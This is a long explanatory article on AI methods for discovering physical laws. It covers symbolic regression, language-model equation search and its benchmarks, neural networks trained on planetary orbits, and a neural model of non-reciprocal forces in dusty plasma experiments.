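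Simplification comes late in the cycle because a redundant expression can be a step toward a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals 0 but is one mutation away from x·x − x·y, which may be useful. A program that simplified after every step would reduce the first expression to 0 before that mutation could happen.

A long enough formula can fit the noise in the data, as a large network can. PySR therefore keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, measured by default as the number of nodes. Removing every formula that is no more accurate than a simpler one leaves the *Pareto front*, where reducing the error requires a more complex formula. PySR also penalizes levels of complexity that have recently become common in the search, so that it keeps exploring both short and long formulas.

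A person or a rule then has to choose one formula from the front. PySR's default rule discards formulas with more than 1.5 times the lowest error, then picks the remaining one where the error fell most steeply for the complexity added. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, give the usual argument for preferring simple models, that they overfit less and carry over better to new conditions. But when *EvoMO-SR* (2026) compared three ways of choosing from the front, the formula with the lowest training error did best both inside and outside the training range, ahead of the simplest formula and the one at the bend in the curve. The data there came from known formulas, though, and the most accurate formula on the front is a riskier choice when measurements are noisy.

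### From BACON to PySR

BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the 1970s, looked for constant ratios, products and differences among the measured quantities instead of breeding formulas, as King recounts. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. For the Earth, Jupiter and Neptune, distance divided by period falls from 1 to 0.44 to 0.18, while distance squared divided by period rises from 1 to 2.28 to 5.49. Multiplying the two gives 1.00 for all three planets, which is Kepler's third law. But BACON worked on idealized data, and rules of this kind work poorly on noisy data.

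Genetic programming, the breeding method, became popular around 1990. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson built it into Eureqa in 2009 and selected formulas by trading off error against complexity. Cranmer credits Eureqa with helping make the technique practical for real, noisy data, but Eureqa is proprietary and scientists now seldom use it.

SINDy (2016), which Brunton helped to invent, starts with a library of candidate terms that people supply, such as θ, θ², θ³ and sin θ. It searches for the fewest terms that, multiplied by constants and added up, reproduce how a system changes over time. It needs relatively little data, and users can impose known physics such as the conservation of energy. However, it can only add up terms that are in its library.

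AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, followed in 2020. It uses the units of the variables to simplify the problem and trains a neural network on the data to look for symmetries, such as an output that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Each symmetry lets it split the problem into easier ones. Cranmer released PySR the same year. Researchers have since used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravity from orbital data.

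Engineers also use symbolic regression on laboratory data. *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律* (陈, 2026) describes GraphED, a program from the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo that searches for laws relating the stress in a solid to its deformation and temperature. It looks for one formula that fits several materials at once, with different constants for each, just as Kepler's law has one constant for the planets and another for Jupiter's moons. On experimental data for alloy steel, lithium metal and oil-filled rubber, its formulas did better than the traditional ones.

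### Four formulas for one pendulum

If the pendulum's table of data stops at 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, sin θ has close rivals.

| Formula | Nodes | Largest error up to 0.2 radians | Value at 2 radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.0013 | 2.000 |
| sin θ | 2 | 0 | 0.909 |
| θ − θ³/6 | 7 | 0.0000027 | 0.667 |
| θ/(1 + θ²/6) | 9 | 0.0000062 | 1.200 |

The last three formulas agree to within 0.00001 over the whole range of the data, but at 2 radians, with the weight above the pivot, they give very different values. If the measurements were accurate only to 0.001, nobody could tell the sine from the cubic below about 0.65 radians (37 degrees).

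Preferring simpler formulas gives the right answer here only because sine counts as a single node. The user decides which operations PySR may use. Without sine, the front runs from θ to the cubic, and PySR will recommend the cubic. The list of allowed operations is an inductive bias, like a network's, but a person can read it in the settings and change it.

The most direct remedy is to collect data from a wider range. One accurate measurement at 2 radians would eliminate all the wrong formulas in the table. Collecting such data isn't always possible, since astronomers can't move a planet and engineers may not want to test a bridge until it breaks.

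Dimensional analysis removes formulas whose units don't match. It cannot help with the table, because an angle in radians has no units and all four formulas pass. It helps much more with the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. Suppose this period depends on the rod's length *L* in metres, the weight's mass in kilograms, the strength of gravity *g* in metres per second squared, and the angle of the swing. The mass drops out, since nothing else contains kilograms to cancel it, and the only remaining combination measured in seconds is √(L/g). Units alone therefore show that the period must be √(L/g) times some function of the angle, and the program only has to find that function from the data.

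A third remedy is to ask which formula follows from accepted theory. For the pendulum, gravity pulls straight down and the rod lets the weight move only along a circle. The part of gravity's pull that points along the circle is exactly proportional to sin θ, which rules out the other formulas.

Two programs automate this kind of check. In AI-Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues published in 2023, symbolic regression proposes formulas and an automated theorem prover tries to derive each one from axioms that people have written down. If it can't, the program estimates how far the candidate lies from the formula that the axioms do imply. The researchers tried it on Kepler's third law, on Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks, and on Irving Langmuir's for gases sticking to surfaces. AI-Hilbert (2024), by Ryan Cory-Wright, Cornelio and others, merges the two steps. It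 writes the axioms and the unknown formula as polynomials and searches directly for a formula that both fits the data and follows from the axioms. Along with the formula it returns the multipliers that combine the axioms into it, so anyone can check the derivation by algebra. (A sine is not a polynomial, so a user would have to describe the pendulum by its horizontal and vertical position instead.)

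The weak point is that somebody has to supply the right axioms, although AI-Hilbert can drop some if they contradict each other or the data. A theorem prover given the accepted physics of 1900 as its axioms could not have derived Planck's radiation formula, even though the formula fitted the measurements.

### Language models join the search

PySR treats θ as a column of numbers. A language model can also use the column's label, and if the label is "angle of a pendulum", sine is an obvious function to try. Developers have given language models more and more of the work.

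In LLM-SR, a language model writes candidate formulas as short computer programs with blanks for the constants. An optimizer fills in the constants, and the best candidates go back into the model's prompt for revision. LaSR uses a language model to describe in words what the successful formulas have in common, then uses those descriptions to guide a search that PySR partly carries out.

Other systems keep PySR's algorithm unchanged and have the language model choose its settings. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), the model selects the variables and operations, restricts how the operations may nest, and supplies starting formulas. The controller in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) receives the meanings of the variables, up to 100 rows of data, and a review of the previous round. It can define new variables from the old ones, and their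 units are checked. It must give evidence for each operation it picks.

In the newest designs, the model runs the whole investigation. In *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026), it writes code to analyse the data, submits an equation for evaluation, and revises the equation based on the result.

### Why the tests disguise their equations

For years the standard test was AI Feynman's set of 100 equations, mostly from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Cranmer objected that it supplies the data with the physical constants, which scientists originally had to discover together with the law. Language models later created a worse problem because they were trained on the textbooks, so they may recognize a formula from its variable names and hardly use the data.

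Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found signs of this. When they repeatedly sampled formulas for the Feynman problems from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, whereas in a real search it would fall gradually. They then built 239 harder problems in two groups.

*LSR-Transform* contains 111 rearranged textbook equations, each solved for a variable that was originally an input. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, normally gives the force between two masses. A rearranged version would use the force to find the distance between them. The authors removed problems that a language model could solve without data. Even so, GPT-4o-mini found 8 of the 111 formulas from the problem description alone.

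*LSR-Synth* has 128 problems that mix familiar terms with invented ones. In one, a chemical with concentration *A* disappears at the ordinary rate kA² while an invented term, k′A²/(1 + βA⁴), adds some back. No textbook contains the combination, so a model has to infer at least part of it from the data.

A formula counts as recovered if it has the right form, whatever the values of its constants. Another language model, GPT-4o, judges whether the form is right, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6 percent of a sample. The best system in 2025, LLM-SR, recovered 35 of the formulas in LSR-Transform, or 31.5 percent.

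A formula can make accurate predictions without being the actual formula, as in the pendulum example. With GPT-4o-mini, LaSR produced formulas that stayed within 10 percent of every test value on 56 of the 111 problems, but it recovered the actual formula on only 7. This difference makes published scores easy to misread. *InsightSR* (2026), for example, reports 80.18 percent on LSR-Transform, but this is the share within 10 percent, not the share of formulas recovered. Recovery is even harder when the data include irrelevant variables. In *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), PySR recovered 60 percent of an easy set of physics formulas, but only 20 percent after the researchers added such variables.

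A formula with the right form predicts better outside the range of the data. Every method that Shojaee and colleagues tested on LSR-Synth had larger errors there, especially in chemistry and biology, but the methods that recovered more formulas had smaller errors than the others. Some of the missed formulas may have been impossible for any method to recover. For a later comparison, *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses only the twelve LSR-Synth problems that are moderately complex, have an informative test outside the training range, and have a fit that changes noticeably when any term is left out.

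### SRHarness

In October 2026 a group at Tsinghua University announced a large improvement on the disguised textbook equations. Its system, SRHarness, gives a language model tools for analysis, fitting and formula search. It keeps a permanent record of every candidate and the evidence for it, and controls when the search continues, branches off, restarts or stops. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, SRHarness recovered 104 of the formulas in LSR-Transform (93.69 percent), against 69 (62.16 percent) for SR-Scientist, the previous best. Both systems ran on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

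The group then removed the scientific context and the meanings of the variables, so that the systems had little to go on but numbers.

| System | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| SR-Scientist | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| Codex (same DeepSeek model) | not given | 20.72% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | not given | 68.47% |

The two scores for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show how much depends on the underlying model. SRHarness's score without context may be uncertain by several points, since the article gives starting figures of 79.28 and 74.47 percent for the experiments where the group removed parts of the system.

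SRHarness recovered 23 fewer formulas without the labels, as one would expect if the model had been recalling some formulas. Given the words "force", "mass" and "distance", it can recall Newton's law, rearrange it, and use the data only to confirm the answer. But labels also help in legitimate ways. A physicist who knows that one column is an angle tries sines, and one who knows the units can rule out adding a mass to a time. Removing the labels takes away this help too, so recall probably accounts for only part of the drop.

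Recall may also explain some of the remaining 81 formulas, because an inverse-square law, for example, keeps its shape when the variable names are removed. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) uses LSR-Synth instead because LSR-Transform may be more open to memorization. SRHarness also did well on LSR-Synth, where its numerical accuracy outside the training range was between 78 and 96 percent in the four fields. A newer DeepSeek model raised the overall figure to 92.41 percent. Memory alone could hardly have produced these scores, but they don't show how many of the invented terms SRHarness identified.

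### Reading the result

Anyone can find the fault in the cubic pendulum formula without taking another measurement. A pendulum balanced straight up, at θ = π, feels no sideways push, and sin π is 0. The cubic gives −2.03 there, which is a force of about twice the pendulum's weight. The formula turns negative at √6 radians, or 140 degrees, and beyond that angle gravity would have to push the pendulum upward. Gravity pushes the pendulum back from both sides, so reversing the angle must also reverse the push. A formula with a θ² term therefore fails, even if it fits data from one side perfectly.

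Running a network at θ = π might also catch the same mistake. But each run tests only one point, which somebody has to think of trying, whereas algebra covers all angles at once.

Units can also reveal that a formula is missing a physical quantity. Suppose a program is given data on small swings of many pendulums on Earth and returns *T* = 2.006√*L*, with the period *T* in seconds and the length *L* in metres. The formula is short and accurate, and it would pass any held-out test on Earth. But the two sides have the same units only if 2.006 is in seconds per square root of a metre, so the number must stand for some physical quantity that never varied in the data, in this case 2π/√*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

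Nothing in the formula identifies that quantity as gravity or explains why gravity should matter. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum would take nearly two and a half times as long to swing as the formula predicts. Systems that recover a law often miss the mechanism, so the Tsinghua group built a separate test for mechanisms, MechBench.

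## Planetary orbits: the same problem given to three systems

Records of the planets' past positions can be used to train a model that predicts their future positions. Newton used the same kind of records to work out the law of gravitation. Three research groups have combined the two tasks by training a neural network on orbits, then examining its internal workings or later behaviour to find the force that keeps the planets in orbit. One group used data from the real solar system, and the other two used simulated ones. One group recovered Newton's law, one got a nonsensical result, and one found that the answer depended on how many past positions the network could use.

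### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues took the positions of 31 bodies from NASA's Horizons service: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. The data covered 1980 to 2013 at 30-minute intervals. The group trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for checking.

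Their model was a graph network, which treats each body as a point and links every pair, making 465 links. It calculates the bodies' accelerations at a given moment in four steps:

1. For each link, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body. It outputs an arrow.
2. The program gives the other body the same arrow reversed. This is Newton's third law, that forces come in equal and opposite pairs.
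3. It adds up all the arrows that act on each body.
4. It divides each sum by that body's adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, F = ma, and it makes the arrow a force and the number a mass.

Training adjusted the small network's weights and the masses together until the calculated accelerations matched the data. The researchers set the Sun's mass to 1 as the unit and supplied no other masses. They used only relative positions, which built in the assumption that physics is the same everywhere. They also rotated the whole solar system at random during training to encourage the network to treat all directions alike. Training still had to determine how the force depends on the distance and the two masses.

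The trained network predicted orbits well for a few months and then drifted. The group then used PySR, the symbolic regression program, to find a formula that reproduced the small network's arrows at 500 sampled points. PySR tested more than a hundred million candidates. The candidate that best balanced accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation, GM₁M₂/r², pointing along the line between the bodies.

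Replacing the small network with this formula improved the results. When the group refitted the masses using the formula, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 percent to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. With the refitted masses, it did as well as Newton's law with the true masses.

The remaining errors were mostly in the masses of bodies that hardly affect anything else. A planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit, as it did in the calculation for a circular orbit, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid have little effect on their neighbours. Because the data hardly constrain these masses, a number is underdetermined here rather than a formula.

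Lemos and colleagues say that the recovery was only possible because of what they had built in. Newton also had to find the laws of motion and the idea that one number per body could serve as its mass. The data were also cleaner than telescope readings, because Horizons positions come from calculations that fit the known physics of gravity to observations, so they already follow the law very closely. The study shows that the method can fill in a missing force law when scientists already have the right framework.

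### A transformer without them

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did not supply a framework. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and this one read a sequence of symbols called tokens and predicted the next one. They trained it on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system with a star and up to ten planets. The simulation followed Newton's laws but ignored the planets' pull on one another. To turn positions into tokens, they assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU.

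The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training data. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.) Compared with a baseline that left each planet where it was, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The group then fine-tuned the network, which means they continued its training on a new task with a little data. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points and had it predict the force at the rest. Its force predictions were poor, even though the same network had traced the orbits almost perfectly.

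Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated two-body systems. They took five random samples of 1,000 predictions, called each sample a galaxy, and used PySR to search each one for a formula relating the predictions to the true masses and distances. PySR should have found Newton's law in all five samples, but it found it in none. One sample gave a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), another gave sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all.

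To check that the task was possible, the researchers gave the same labelled examples to an "oracle", a very simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities. It based each prediction on the two most similar examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence that it did not use Newton's law is strong. The evidence that it used five other laws is weaker, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and PySR returns a formula whether or not the data follow one. If the predictions had no simple relation to mass and distance, one would expect PySR to return something like these five unrelated formulas.

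The failure did not depend on the details of the simulation. The group trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses, so both moved noticeably. This time PySR's formula was m₁ divided by eʳ.

### The inductive bias probe

A test on force alone could miss Newtonian mechanics that a network had learned in another form. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. They give the network a few examples of a quantity and look at how it predicts the rest. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should base its predictions on the Newtonian *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine everything that happens next.

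For orbits, the probe works like this:

1. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, by multiplying the state's six numbers by random weights and adding them up. It need not mean anything in physics.
2. They calculate this quantity for one point on each of 100 orbits and fine-tune a copy of the transformer on the 100 answers.
3. They repeat this with new weights and new orbits until they have 100 copies, each fine-tuned on a different quantity.
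4. They run every copy on the same held-out orbits.
5. For each pair of held-out inputs, they measure how far apart the copies' predictions are.
6. They do the same with an oracle that receives the state directly and fits a simple function to it, and they compare the two sets of distances.

The probe measures which inputs the learner treats as alike. It does not score accuracy, because more than one reasonable function can fit 100 examples. Two planets in different simulations may have nearly the same state (mass, position and velocity) but have reached it through different histories. A learner that relies on the state will give them nearly the same value, whatever the invented quantity is, and will usually give different values to planets whose states differ greatly.

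On a graph of the transformer's distances against the oracle's, the results were far from the diagonal line that would show perfect agreement. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. It also did poorly on an easier version, in which it saw two answers from an orbit and predicted the rest of that orbit.

The probe depends only on behaviour, so researchers don't have to work out how the network stores information, but they do have to specify the state in advance. A poor result shows that the network does not extrapolate from that state, but does not show what it uses instead.

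The group's experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may be able to continue an orbit without any representation of force that it could use for another task. Networks trained on transcripts of games almost always predicted legal moves, yet did poorly on the probe when the state was the arrangement of pieces. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves. Training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and the networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as that required.

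In Othello, the researchers tested ten networks, five already trained on transcripts and five not, on new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. Networks that had done better on the probe tended to do better on these questions, although the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question and the measure.

One objection is that the model was small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* notes that 109 million weights is about ten thousand times fewer than the largest language models have, and that some abilities may appear only at larger scale. In a separate small test, Vafa and colleagues tried three large language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, and the full probe would have been too expensive, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of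 five simulated systems, each model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The prompt called these values "outcomes" and did not mention force.

Most of the answers were poor, and PySR did not find Newton's law in them either, though its formulas were simpler than before. The masses stay the same within each system, so anyone who recognized an inverse-square law could have completed the list with one constant and a calculator. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three models, but they failed to apply it to unlabeled numbers. This failure is different from the transformer's, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

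### Two positions or a hundred

Vafa and colleagues attribute the success of Lemos and colleagues to the laws of motion built into the graph network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked whether a transformer could succeed with much less help. They first examined the failed network and found a problem with the 7,000 bins.

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that are random before training, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues tested how well it had learned this with a *linear probe*, which finds the weighted sum of a token's numbers that comes closest to its true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of only 0.86, and when they used it to redraw a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

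A network without accurate positions cannot calculate accurate distances, so it cannot apply an inverse-square law. The group concedes that the network might store positions in a more complicated form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum, which is plausible because the network's forecasts are nearly perfect.

In smaller experiments on simple waves, the learned map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data, according to a formula fitted to these results.

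Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with exact coordinates, which the earlier group had tried and found worse. With exact coordinates, each small error goes into the next prediction and grows, until the predicted path sends the planet into the Sun or far away from it. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network had to learn to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, exact coordinates beat bins for every amount of training data Liu and colleagues tested.

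Even then, the network did not accurately represent force. That required one more change, a limit on how many past positions it could use. The reason for the limit is visible in a standard approximation for calculating an orbit step by step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the Sun. For a short time step, two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only if the network calculates something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse, the shape Kepler found for the orbits, and continue along the curve.

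The group trained transformers with both limits and used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Error in predicting the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

When limited to two positions, the network represents the force almost exactly and the ellipse only roughly. The reverse is true with a limit of a hundred, and limits in between gave intermediate results.

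The network that represents the ellipse predicts better because it is less sensitive to noise. If every position is slightly off, extending a straight line through two points makes the typical error 2.2 times as large after one step and about 70 times as large after fifty. Fitting a curve to a hundred points averages out much of the error.

This result is a problem for the usual way of choosing a model. Researchers commonly train several versions, keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data and discard the others. Here they would have kept the network that learned the ellipse and discarded the one that learned the force, so selecting for accuracy can rule out the model that captures the mechanism. The held-out test would not have revealed this, since it tested both networks on the same kind of orbit.

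The ellipse was correct for these data. The simulation had one planet and a fixed star, so every orbit was an ellipse. If a second, heavy planet pulled on the first, the path would no longer be an ellipse. Someone who knew the force law could add the new pull to the calculation instead of starting again, as they would have to with only the ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents force would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

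Some philosophers would still credit the network that fits ellipses with understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines understanding by degree, so a system has more of it when its internal model captures real regularities more compactly and supports a wider range of successful predictions. An ellipse is a real and very compact regularity. Freeborn argues that neural networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, made of pieces that work locally instead of a few general principles.

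A model can contain the mechanism and also predict accurately. The network with two positions did worse because it had so little information about the planet's speed, not because it calculated a force. Astronomers use many observations to determine a planet's position and speed, and then apply Newton's law. The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted was both the mechanism and the better predictor. The orbit studies show only that lower error on familiar cases does not reliably show which model contains the mechanism.

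The evidence for a "Newtonian" transformer also has limits. All the orbits were simulated with the same central mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass. A linear probe can find the force only if researchers already know its value at each point, which they would not for an undiscovered law. Finding the force this way shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. The network also never wrote out a law. Liu and colleagues suggest adding symbolic regression to do this, much as the 2022 study did.

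The group also took the limit of two positions from physics, because they knew that Newton's equation gives the next position from the last two. Someone studying an unknown system could try several limits, but if they compared them by held-out error, they might well choose the longest.

### Adding physics to the training

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues went back to a transformer with about 109 million weights and 7,000 bins and tried to improve it by adding physics in various ways. During training, one version also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which combines mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit.

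Other versions used positions relative to the star. One of these was also trained to predict how its own internal numbers would change as the planet moved. Another had an added module that calculated a proposed next movement for each body from its distance and motion relative to the other body. Each network received 32 positions per body and generated the next 128.

| Version | Mean squared error in position (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
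|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Also trained on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, extra task | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Relative positions, added module | 0.06 | 0.61 |

These are averages over three training runs. The plain transformer's error varied so much between runs that the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a larger comparison, though, the version with angular momentum did better in all five pairs of runs.

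Again, the most accurate forecaster did not follow the physics most closely. The version with the added module forecast positions best, but two others, with two to three times its error, kept angular momentum closer to constant.

A different version scored highest on the direction of the force. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 25 true forces per orbit, then scored how closely the direction of its predicted forces matched the true direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain transformer averaged 0.337. The version with relative positions and the extra task averaged 0.544, which corresponds to a force pointing 57 degrees away from the star. That was the highest average of the nine versions they tried, although this comparison rests on a single pretraining run.

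## Dusty plasma: a force law learned from an experiment

Physicists at Emory University tried a related method on a laboratory system whose exact forces nobody knew, whereas the researchers in the orbit studies already knew the law they hoped to find. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) filmed plastic particles floating in an electrified gas and trained three small neural networks to infer the forces on them. They circulated an earlier version as *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023).

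### Forces that are not equal and opposite

A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, so it contains free electrons and positively charged ions. A dusty plasma also contains small solid particles. Saturn's rings are one example. Wildfire smoke can be another, and its charged soot can interfere with firefighters' radios, according to Emory News' *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025).

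The electrons in the laboratory plasma are much hotter than the ions, so they hit the particles more often than the ions do. Each particle therefore collects a negative charge of about 10,000 electrons, and the particles repel one another. The plasma between them weakens this repulsion, and the *screening length* measures how quickly the repulsion fades with distance.

In the experiment, an electric field holds the particles up just above a metal plate, and ions stream down past them toward the plate. Each particle's negative charge bends the ions' paths so that they bunch together below it, forming a positively charged region called an ion wake. Suppose one particle floats higher than its neighbour and a little to the side. Its wake is close to the lower particle and attracts it. The lower particle's wake is farther away and has little effect on the upper particle, which is simply repelled.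 The two forces are therefore *non-reciprocal*, meaning not equal and opposite.

Newton's third law still holds for the whole system, because the ions carry away the missing momentum. But a model that includes only the dust has to allow unequal forces. The graph network that recovered gravity from planetary orbits could not have described this system, since its designers made every pair of forces equal and opposite.

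### Fifty seconds of film

Yu and colleagues suspended 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each roughly 8 to 13 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, in argon plasma about 5 mm above the plate. A magnet inside the plate made the ions swirl, which kept the particles circulating in a space about 10 mm wide and 1 mm deep. Smaller groups tended to settle into a rotating crystal, where the distances between particles hardly change, so the data can't show how the force depends on distance.

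A sheet of laser light swept up and down through the particles while a high-speed camera photographed the slices. Stacking the slices gave each particle's position in three dimensions, 200 times a second. The group ran five experiments. The one with 15 particles lasted 49.4 seconds, which makes about 9,900 snapshots. (The transformer that failed to learn gravity had trained on 10 million simulated solar systems.)

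### Three networks and one sum

The model starts from Newton's second law and splits each particle's horizontal acceleration into three parts:

acceleration = forces from other particles + force from the surroundings − drag coefficient × velocity

Both forces here are divided by the particle's mass. A separate network calculates each part using only the inputs that should matter for it.

| Part | Inputs | Output |
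|---|---|---|
| Forces between particles | Horizontal distance between two particles, both heights, both sizes | Strength of one particle's push or pull on the other |
| Surroundings | Position and size of one particle | Strength and direction of the force |
| Drag | Size of one particle | Drag coefficient |

Nobody can weigh a particle while it floats, but heavier particles float lower, so the group used each particle's average height as a proxy for its size. The model leaves out vertical forces because gravity and the electric force that balances it are about a hundred times stronger than the other forces, and separating out the weaker ones would have required faster imaging.

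The film shows only the total acceleration, so the training program adds up the three parts, compares the sum with the measured motion, and adjusts all the networks together.

Calculating acceleration from successive positions magnifies small errors. The group assumed tracking errors of about 0.005 mm in its simulations. With positions 0.005 seconds apart, that produces an error of about 490 mm/s² in the acceleration. Two small particles half a millimetre apart in the same simulations accelerated each other by only about 280 mm/s². The training program avoids this problem by comparing weighted averages over 0.08 seconds. Because the weights rise smoothly from zero and return to it, the program can use integration by parts, a standard rule of calculus, to differentiate the weights instead of the noisy positions.

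The three networks have only about 3,300 weights in total, and training takes two or three hours on a desktop computer. But Emory News reports that the four researchers met weekly for more than a year to settle on the structure.

Justin Burton, who led the experimental side, says the method is "not a black box". Each network has a few inputs and models one physical effect, so a researcher can vary one input, hold the others constant and plot the result, even though the individual weights are no easier to interpret than those of any other network. For two nearly identical particles, one 0.15 mm higher than the other, the plot shows that at close range the force on the upper particle is about twice that on the lower one. When the height difference is 0.3 mm, the upper particle attracts the lower one.

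Two particles at the same height should exert equal forces on each other, because neither is in the other's wake. The network has to give this result for identical particles, since its inputs are the same in both directions, so the real test is a pair of different sizes. The network calculates force divided by mass. For one such pair, the two curves had the same shape but differed by a factor of 2.6, as they would if the forces were equal and one particle were 2.6 times as heavy.

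### Checking the parts as well as the sum

To test the model on held-out data, the group cut each recording into ten consecutive stretches, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every stretch had served as the test once. The average R² was between 0.991 and 0.996 in the five experiments. By the paper's conversion, these scores correspond to typical errors of 6 to 9 percent in the acceleration. Ilya Nemenman, the senior theorist, described the result to Emory News as an accuracy of more than 99 percent, but R² is not a percentage of correct answers. The test used the same particles under the same conditions as the training, so it doesn't show how well the model would do in a different plasma.

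A more basic difficulty is that the networks can add up to the correct total even when individual networks are wrong. For example, if the particles only circled at a steady rate, a particle's velocity would depend entirely on its position, and training could move some of the drag into the surroundings network without changing the total. The group therefore checked the separate networks by estimating the particles' masses in two ways.

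One estimate of the particle's mass uses Epstein's law, a standard formula for drag in a thin gas. The law gives the drag coefficient as 12.2 times the pressure in pascals, divided by the particle's diameter in micrometres. At a pressure of 1 pascal, a coefficient of 0.95 per second implies a diameter of 12.8 micrometres. A sphere of this plastic with that diameter has a mass of about 1.66 nanograms (billionths of a gram).

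The other estimate comes from the forces between particles at equal heights. Because those forces are equal and opposite, the lighter particle accelerates more, and the ratio of the accelerations gives the ratio of the masses. The two estimates agreed closely across the five experiments, although the training did not require them to agree.

The check is only partly independent, because the group set the average mass of the largest particles to the manufacturer's figure, 1.65 nanograms. The forces between particles can't determine the overall scale, since dividing every mass by 4 and every charge by 2 would leave the accelerations unchanged. But the relative masses came from the data, and an interaction network whose output included part of the drag or the surrounding forces would probably have got them wrong.

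### Two assumptions that did not hold

To extract charges and screening lengths, Yu and colleagues fitted the network's curves for particles at equal heights to the usual formula for repulsion in a plasma:

force = (A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the distance between the particles, λ is the screening length, and *A* is proportional to the product of their charges.

A common theory treats each particle as a small metal sphere that charges up until it reaches a certain voltage. Particles at the same height in the same plasma should all reach the same voltage, so their charge should be proportional to their diameter, and therefore to their mass to the power 1/3. The measured power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. At a power of 0.80, a particle with twice the diameter has more than five times the charge, instead of the twofold increase the theory predicts.

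The theory did well at the lowest pressure. The trend with pressure is based on only three values, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.20 pascals, with one experiment each at the lowest and highest. The group can't explain the trend. The obvious candidate is collisions between ions and gas atoms, which become more frequent at higher pressure, but existing theory predicts that they would lower the power below 1/3.

The second assumption is that the screening length depends on the plasma and not on the particles in it. The group got good fits only by giving different pairs different screening lengths, which varied almost threefold within one experiment and were longer for larger particles.

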